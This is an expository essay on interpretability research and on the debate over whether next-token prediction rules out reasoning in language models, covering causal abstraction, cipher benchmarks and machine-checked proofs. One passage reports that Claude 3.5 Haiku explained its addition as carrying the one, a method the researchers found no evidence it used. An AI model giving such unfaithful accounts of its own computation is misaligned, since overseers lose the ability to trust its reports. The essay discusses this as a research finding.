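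Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the information a network contains with the information it uses. They trained simple classifiers that could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested. When they replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 63% of its lines (95% interval 48% to 78%), but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. To change the rhyme in those two models, Ma and Rui had to replace the activations at the last word of the first line, which the models kept using as they generated text.

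These models all complete couplets, but they do it in different ways, and a reader couldn't tell from the poems which model used which method. A classifier would also have missed the difference, because the information was present at the line break in all three. *What's the plan?* (2026) also found that changes at the last word of the first line worked in every model it tested, while changes at the line break worked only in some, including Gemma2 9B.

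### Adding one way and explaining another

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the answer, leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another set computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

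The researchers found the same features active in the conversation where the model gave this explanation. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to learn to add by whatever method improved its predictions. Tests of faithfulness usually check whether written reasoning leaves something out, but this explanation describes a calculation for which the researchers found no evidence.

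The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of a journal, it helped Claude predict the year of publication, 1995, from the year the journal began. When the researchers swapped it for the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. In another test, Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Replacing its "Texas" features with "California" ones changed the answer to "Sacramento", so Claude used the state as an intermediate step, but it also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

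These accounts are very incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The second model doesn't explain how attention moves information between tokens, and its other errors remain unexplained. The interventions show that these mechanisms affect the output in the cases studied, but not how often Claude relies on them.

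### When is a probabilistic description also a causal one?

A probabilistic model of a chatbot can include variables such as a persona or a plan. The theory of causal abstraction gives conditions under which such variables also describe causes in the system itself. It requires a rule, τ, that translates each detailed state of the system into a state of the simpler model. The two must agree under interventions:

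τ(result of changing the system) = result of the matching change in the simpler model

For the parity program with one bit of memory, τ could map 0 to "even so far" and 1 to "odd so far". Flipping the bit then has the same effect as switching between "even" and "odd" in the simpler model. The program with the table produces the same outputs but has no such bit to flip.

*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) applies a version of this idea to a language model that simulates a coin. The simpler model has two variables: the state of the coin before the toss, which will lead to heads or tails with equal probability, and the side on which it lands. An observer asks the language model to flip, toss or simulate a coin, using each wording a third of the time, and translates "Heads" and "Tails" in the output into the two results. The simulation succeeds if the translated outputs have the same distribution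 as the observer's coin. Otherwise, the size of the difference measures how good the approximation is.

Whether a language model simulates a fair coin depends on the network, the sampler and how the observer translates the output. Suppose the network gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. With ordinary sampling, the probability of heads is off by 0.01. With greedy decoding, the model always writes "Heads", and the error rises to 0.5. The simulation also fails if the network gives "Heads" a probability of 0.9. A model that writes "H" and "T" with equal probability succeeds only if the observer accepts those letters as heads and tails.

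Simmons's definitions allow for interventions, such as placing the coin on the table heads up instead of tossing it, but the worked example assumes that nobody intervenes. If someone did, the language model would still write "Tails" half the time when given the same three prompts. To match the coin, the observer would need a different prompt, perhaps one that says the coin is lying heads up, and the model would have to answer "Heads" every time.

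Even that would test only outputs. The example uses nothing from the language model except the prompt tokens, the sampler's random numbers and the response tokens. Two networks with the same next-token distributions would get the same result, however different they were inside.

A description is about the computation inside the language model only if τ translates activations and the interventions change them. The taxi experiment comes close to meeting these conditions. Its simpler model has a variable for the current intersection, the averaged directions translate activations into intersections, and changing the activations usually had the effect that the map predicts. The match was approximate and got worse on long rides.

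The translation also has to be reasonably simple. If we could pair a rock's physical states with the steps of a program however we liked, even the rock would seem to carry out every computation of a certain kind, a problem the philosopher David Chalmers discussed in 1996. The taxi study avoids this problem because it fixed one direction for each intersection and used those directions to predict the effects of edits in thousands of situations.

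A mixture of personas would have to meet the same standard. Researchers would need to find something in the activations that corresponds to a persona's weight, change it, and check that responses to many kinds of prompts shift as the mixture predicts. Bigelow and colleagues did part of this in their steering experiments, but only for yes-or-no answers to statements that fitted the persona.

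## Does "it only predicts the next token" count against reasoning?

People who say that a language model only predicts the next token usually mean that it doesn't reason. The phrase describes a model's output and the first phase of its training. Most people think of reasoning as something that happens between a question and its answer, and two systems can produce identical outputs through entirely different processes. Whether the phrase counts against reasoning also depends on what "reasoning" means, and the two sides of the dispute often use the word differently.

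### Three senses of reasoning

Reliable inference means reaching valid conclusions consistently, including when someone rewords the problem or changes its details. Intermediate computation means reaching an answer through internal steps that represent parts of the problem, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku used a representation of Texas to connect Dallas to Austin. Conscious thought is what a person experiences while working something out.

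A system can have some of these without the others. A lookup table of correct answers gives reliable inference on the questions it covers, with no intermediate computation. A pocket calculator has both reliable inference and intermediate computation for arithmetic, but hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. A tired student may think hard about a sum and still get it wrong.

Researchers can measure reliable inference by altering questions and can find intermediate computation by changing a network's activations, but they have no agreed test for conscious thought.

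### Form without meaning

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They defined meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker uses them to communicate. In their thought experiment, a very intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages and starts replying in place of one of them. The octopus can handle small talk, but when the other person is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

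In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) called language models stochastic parrots, meaning that they join pieces of language by probability, without reference to meaning. They state that text from a language model isn't based on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind. Much of the paper is about other problems, such as the cost of large models and the poor documentation of their training text.

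This is mainly a claim about understanding, but the part about a model of the world also concerns intermediate computation, and researchers can test that part. The transformer trained on random taxi routes contained a usable map of Manhattan, so training on text alone can produce a model of what the text describes. Bender and Koller could still reply that nothing connects this map to the real Manhattan or gives the network anything to communicate.

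Calling a language model a parrot is also different from saying that it predicts the next token, as Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. A real parrot mimics sounds without predicting words, and a system that does predict words might, in principle, use their meanings to do so.

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue against crediting language models with abduction, which means inferring a likely cause from an observation, such as rain from a wet lawn. If a user asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, a chatbot may suggest a weak battery or thick engine oil, then choose the battery as more likely. People who write about car trouble often list some causes and settle on one, and Floridi and colleagues argue that the model produces text of the same form without weighing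 the explanations. In their view, it proposes explanations but doesn't check them against the world. They suggest that when a model does well on a hard test, it may have seen many similar problems.

They are right that a model without tools can't check its explanations against the world. But they infer what happens inside the model from how developers train it and from examples of its output, and this evidence can't rule out intermediate computation. They also describe an answer as the most common continuation of the prompt in the training data, which can't be literally true of most prompts. There are about 8 × 10¹⁵ pairs of eight-digit numbers, and a large training corpus has tens of trillions of tokens, so most of their sums never appear in it. A model that adds these pairs correctly must compute the answers somehow, because it has no frequencies to look up.

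### A language model as a Markov kernel

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) states the case against reasoning mathematically. The paper starts from common definitions of reasoning as thinking about something in a logical and systematic way. It then describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a rule that gives each context a probability distribution over next tokens. The theorems about endless text use the same description. Højer writes the kernel as κ and defines two ways it could behave logically.

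A kernel has transformation invariance if rewording a context without changing its logic hardly changes the next-token distribution:

distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε

Here t(x) is any such rewording of the context x, and the dot stands for all possible next tokens. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of tokens. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with 0.1, and a rewording changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2.

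A kernel has inferential invariance for a rule of logic if it nearly always draws the conclusion that the rule supports:

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ, whenever y follows from x by the rule

Modus ponens is the rule that leads from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B". To measure how closely a model follows it, let δ be the smallest number for which the model gives the correct conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ under every rewording of the context. Suppose the context is "If it rains, the match is off. It is raining. So the match is", and a model gives "off" a probability of 0.97. If that probability falls to 0.80 when someone rewords the premises, δ is at least 0.20. For a model that always follows the rule, δ is 0.

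Højer argues that training makes a model match its training text but doesn't enforce either kind of invariance. Output that looks logical reflects regularities in that text, which no logical mechanism guarantees. Højer concludes that what models do should be called "inference", in the statistical sense of predicting from data, rather than "reasoning".

### From the kernel to the verdict

Describing a language model as a Markov kernel can't show that it doesn't reason, because every program with a finite memory is a Markov chain too. Its state is everything in its memory, including its current place in the program. For example, a program could test arguments about up to 20 simple statements by trying every combination of true and false (at most 1,048,576) and accepting a conclusion only if it holds whenever the premises do. This program never makes a logical mistake, and it is a Markov kernel.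 A program that answers at random is also a Markov kernel, so we can't tell from that description whether a system reasons.

A system can have both regularities in its kernel and explicit logical mechanisms, although Højer contrasts them. The two parity programs have the same kernel, but only one of them works out its answers.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of argument the Redescription Fallacy. A critic describes what a system does as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction and concludes from this alone that the system can't be a good model of some mental ability.

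Describing next-token prediction as building a proof doesn't show that a model reasons validly. *On the (Intuitionistic) Logic of Next-Token Prediction* (2026) gives such a description using the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic that matches propositions with data types in a programming language and proofs with programs. The text so far corresponds to a function that needs another input. Predicting a token supplies that input, which corresponds to a step of modus ponens. But these steps connect tokens, so a model could take all of them while writing an argument full of fallacies.

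The two invariance measures don't depend on the Markov description and can find real failures, but they need some adjustment. Translating a question into French may change the answer from "yes" to "oui", which gives a distance close to 1 even though the conclusion is the same. A model that reasons in writing may start with the same word after both versions of a question, which gives a distance close to 0, and then reach different answers. Comparing the total probabilities of the final answers solves both problems. Researchers also need both measures, since a model that always answers "yes" has perfect transformation invariance.

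A failure of invariance shows that a model isn't fully reliable, but people fail such tests too. Højer cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the principle that rational choices shouldn't depend on wording, and they also showed that people often violate it. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) compares a human mistake with a similar one by language models. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built the Ark. Language models have had similar trouble with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon turns out to be the boy's mother. They kept answering that the surgeon was the mother even when the riddle stated that the mother had died.

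A few such failures don't show that models are unable to reason, just as people's mistakes on the Moses question don't show that people are. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept that a severe enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence against an ability. They add that it is hard to decide which departures from human performance should count, because models make some mistakes that people don't make but outperform people on other tasks.

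### What training does and doesn't enforce

Højer's best argument, which doesn't rely on a Markov kernel, is that next-token training doesn't require a model to be logical. If writers draw a fallacious conclusion in 30% of texts containing a certain kind of argument, a model that matches those texts gives that conclusion a probability of 0.3. Even if every text were logical, no corpus could include every possible wording, and the loss doesn't measure what a model would do with the missing ones. Training therefore doesn't guarantee that a model that solves one version of a problem will solve another.

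The lack of a guarantee is a good reason to test a model before relying on it, but it doesn't show what the model has learned. A general method may be the most compact way to predict many cases, as with the parity of 300 bits, and training may find that method even though nothing requires it to. Reinforcement learning weakens the argument further. If a program checks the answers and the problems come in many wordings, a model gets the most reward by answering them all correctly. Training then pushes the model towards consistency on those problems, though it guarantees nothing about others.

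Calling the process "inference" instead of "reasoning" doesn't help much, because "inference" is ambiguous too. Logicians use it for drawing a conclusion from premises, and engineers use it for running a trained model. The definition of reasoning Højer uses also includes thinking. If that means conscious thought, even a model with ε and δ equal to zero wouldn't qualify. Højer plans to train small transformers on artificial data with a controlled logical structure and measure how both values change. Those experiments would provide evidence about how reliably the models draw conclusions, whether we call that inference or reasoning.

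### Levels of description

Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten blog, February 2026) argues that "just a next-token predictor" confuses a training process with what it produces. Evolution shaped the human brain by selecting for survival and reproduction, but someone solving a mathematics problem isn't thinking about either. Similarly, a network trained to predict tokens needn't work by tracking which tokens tend to appear together. Alexander adds that, according to an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns by prediction, though of sensory input rather than tokens.

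The post's main example is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This is purely a next-token task, but the network does it by tracking how many characters the line has so far. It represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares the count with the line's expected length by an operation like rotating the curve. A description in terms of tokens and frequencies would miss this intermediate computation. Training can also produce computations that are useful only much later in a text, because it adjusts the processing of each token to improve the prediction of every token after it.

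The comparison with evolution shows that we can't infer a network's method from its training objective. To show that a particular network reasons, we still need evidence about that network. Alexander also claims that, at one level, people and models both do mathematics by ordinary thinking, such as carrying the one. But Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by a different method, even though its explanation described carrying the one.

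Grzankowski, Downes and Forber object mainly to the word "just". A critic who reduces a model to next-token prediction could go further and reduce it to multiplying numbers. Critics stop at tokens because developers trained the network to predict them. But a product's function can change if its makers redevelop it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its manufacturer added colours and moulds. People also use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its function is still to displace water, because its makers never changed the formula to suit other uses. The philosophers argue that language models are like Play-Doh, because post-training optimises them for answering questions and giving advice.

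They also argue that reducing a model to next-token prediction loses explanations. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict next tokens, so next-token prediction can't explain why the first is good at questions about pitchers and bad at questions about whisking eggs. For that, we need to know what each model has learned about how words and sentences fit together. These are good arguments against "just", but they don't establish reasoning, because a system whose function is to give advice might still look it all up in a table.

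Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues argue that explaining a model's output as next-token prediction makes explaining it as reasoning unnecessary only if the two explanations compete and prediction is the better one. Often they don't compete. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a next-token task and a logic problem. Prediction also explains too little, because it fits whatever a model writes. By contrast, the hypothesis that a model can reason about other people's beliefs implies that it will do well on new problems of that kind, which researchers can test.

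In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that the parrot metaphor suited early language models but no longer suits models that write out an approach, test it and correct their own mistakes. They call this simulated reasoning and argue that it is a form of reasoning, although it is brittle and lacks common sense and any grounding in the world. Whether a simulation counts as the real thing depends on what it simulates. A simulated addition gives a real sum, but a simulated storm produces no real rain. Simulating reasoning well enough is the same as doing it if reasoning means reliable inference, but it may not be if reasoning means conscious thought.

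### Errors that the training objective predicts

Even if a training objective doesn't rule out reasoning, it may still affect where a model goes wrong. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that models are trained to predict internet text. They predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same difficulty, and better when the right answer was a probable piece of text.

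They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, called rot-13, is common online because people use it to hide spoilers. Someone who knows the method can decode any shift. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13. It decoded the same sentence from a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer online, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

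To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and finally "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Some of GPT-4's results were:

| Task | Easier condition | Accuracy | Harder condition | Accuracy |
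|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Probable answer | 51% | Improbable answer | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probable answer | 97% | Improbable answer | 53% |
| Write text in Pig Latin | Usual rules | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |
| Encode in rot-13 | Probable input | 21% | Improbable input | 11% |

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of the answer's probability with Bayes' rule:

p(answer | coded message) ∝ p(coded message | answer) × p(answer)

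For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right would determine the answer, because only one answer fits the message. An imperfect decoder leaves several candidates, and the second factor then gives the most weight to the one that is most common in ordinary text. Suppose the right answer fits the message ten times as well as its only rival, but the rival is 50 times as likely in ordinary text. The right answer then has odds of 10 to 50, or a probability of 17%. If better decoding makes the right answer fit 1,000 times as well as the rival, its probability rises to 95%.

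The researchers describe the problem a model solves and leave open how the model solves it, including whether it stores these two factors separately. They take this distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. They also emphasise that some tasks are harder for models, not impossible.

These are failures of reliable inference, since a program that shifted letters would do equally well on every sentence. But guessing can't explain the results either, because nobody could guess a shuffled sentence word for word. GPT-4 must have used the letters of the message to decode the 13% of shuffled sentences it got right.

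A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same team (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before it answered. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still depended on how probable the answer was, rising from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The rarity of the task had a much weaker effect. Earlier models did far worse at making acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, but o1 scored 99.9% and 100% on the two versions, though it used far more tokens on the rare one. When the researchers made alphabetical sorting harder by starting every word with the letter i, o1 did better at normal order than at reverse order.

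Better instructions seem to help most with unusual tasks. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which tests a way to generate such instructions automatically, cites earlier work in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B were good at decoding text shifted by 1, 3 or 13 letters but worse at other shifts. The generated instructions improved accuracy more on the less common shifts, possibly because they explained how to wrap around the alphabet. They didn't help every model on every shift, and GPT-4o got worse at a shift of 10.

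*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses ciphers to look directly for a model's preferences. It asks a model to work out the shift from a message that contains no evidence for any particular shift, so the answers should reflect which shifts the model favours by default.

The o1 results show that training a model to reason can greatly reduce these effects without removing them. The effects may be even smaller in the best models of late 2026, which are much stronger than o1.

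### Proofs that a computer has checked

Critics have also argued that a system that writes one token at a time can't produce a long, valid derivation, because errors accumulate. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a major open problem in optimisation. The conjecture concerns polyhedra, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. It held that a path along the edges always connects any two corners, with a length that grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of sides. The disproof passed Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts discussed the result in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), and the mathematician Gil Kalai discussed it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture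 Is False...* (November 2026).

Such proofs refute the claim that token-by-token generation rules out long valid derivations. A checker can only reject bad proofs, so the model still has to generate the valid ones. Suppose a proof has 10,000 tokens, and at each position a model picks at random between one token that works and one that doesn't. It would find a valid proof about once in 10³⁰¹⁰ attempts, too rarely for checking to help. A model that produces such proofs must concentrate its probability heavily on valid steps or repair its mistakes along the way.

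The Hirsch result also weakens the idea that models succeed only on problems like those they have already seen solved. No proof existed for a model to copy. Some steps in the proof may resemble steps in earlier proofs, but the same is true of mathematicians' proofs.

A single proof is much weaker evidence about reliability. If only one attempt in 1,000 is valid, a system that makes 5,000 attempts and checks them all will find a valid proof 99.3% of the time. Every proof that passes the check is valid, even though most of the model's attempts fail. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that claims about ability should therefore specify the whole system, including its tools and sampler settings. In one of Lin's examples, a model with access to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

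A valid proof also doesn't show how the system found it. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. EQP had no language model. It searched systematically by applying fixed rules to equations. Lean would accept a correct proof from a program like EQP, a language model or a person. To find out whether a language model represented the polyhedra in some way or relied on many narrower patterns, researchers would have to examine and change its activations, as they did with the taxi model.

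### From good output to a human-like mind

Lin describes inferring human-like thought from impressive output as the opposite mistake to dismissing models as mere predictors. The dismissal assumes that a simple training objective can't produce real ability, but ability isn't proof of beliefs, intentions or experience either. Lin recommends describing what a system can do and how reliably, and keeping words like "belief" for carefully defined roles. EQP, for example, solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and few people would take that as evidence that it was conscious.

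Next-token training counts more against conscious thought than against the other senses of reasoning. When a model solves new logic problems, its training objective alone doesn't explain how it gets the answers right. But if it writes that it finds a problem frustrating, we don't need to suppose that it feels anything, because its training text contains many similar remarks by people. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept that in this case the explanation from training plausibly does compete with the explanation from feeling. They are willing to attribute beliefs and desires to models on fairly undemanding definitions, but are more cautious about consciousness.

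This weakens the evidence from what models write about their experiences, but it doesn't show that models have no experiences. Such remarks would be stronger evidence from a model whose training text never described conscious experience, but removing every such description from a corpus of trillions of tokens would be extremely difficult.
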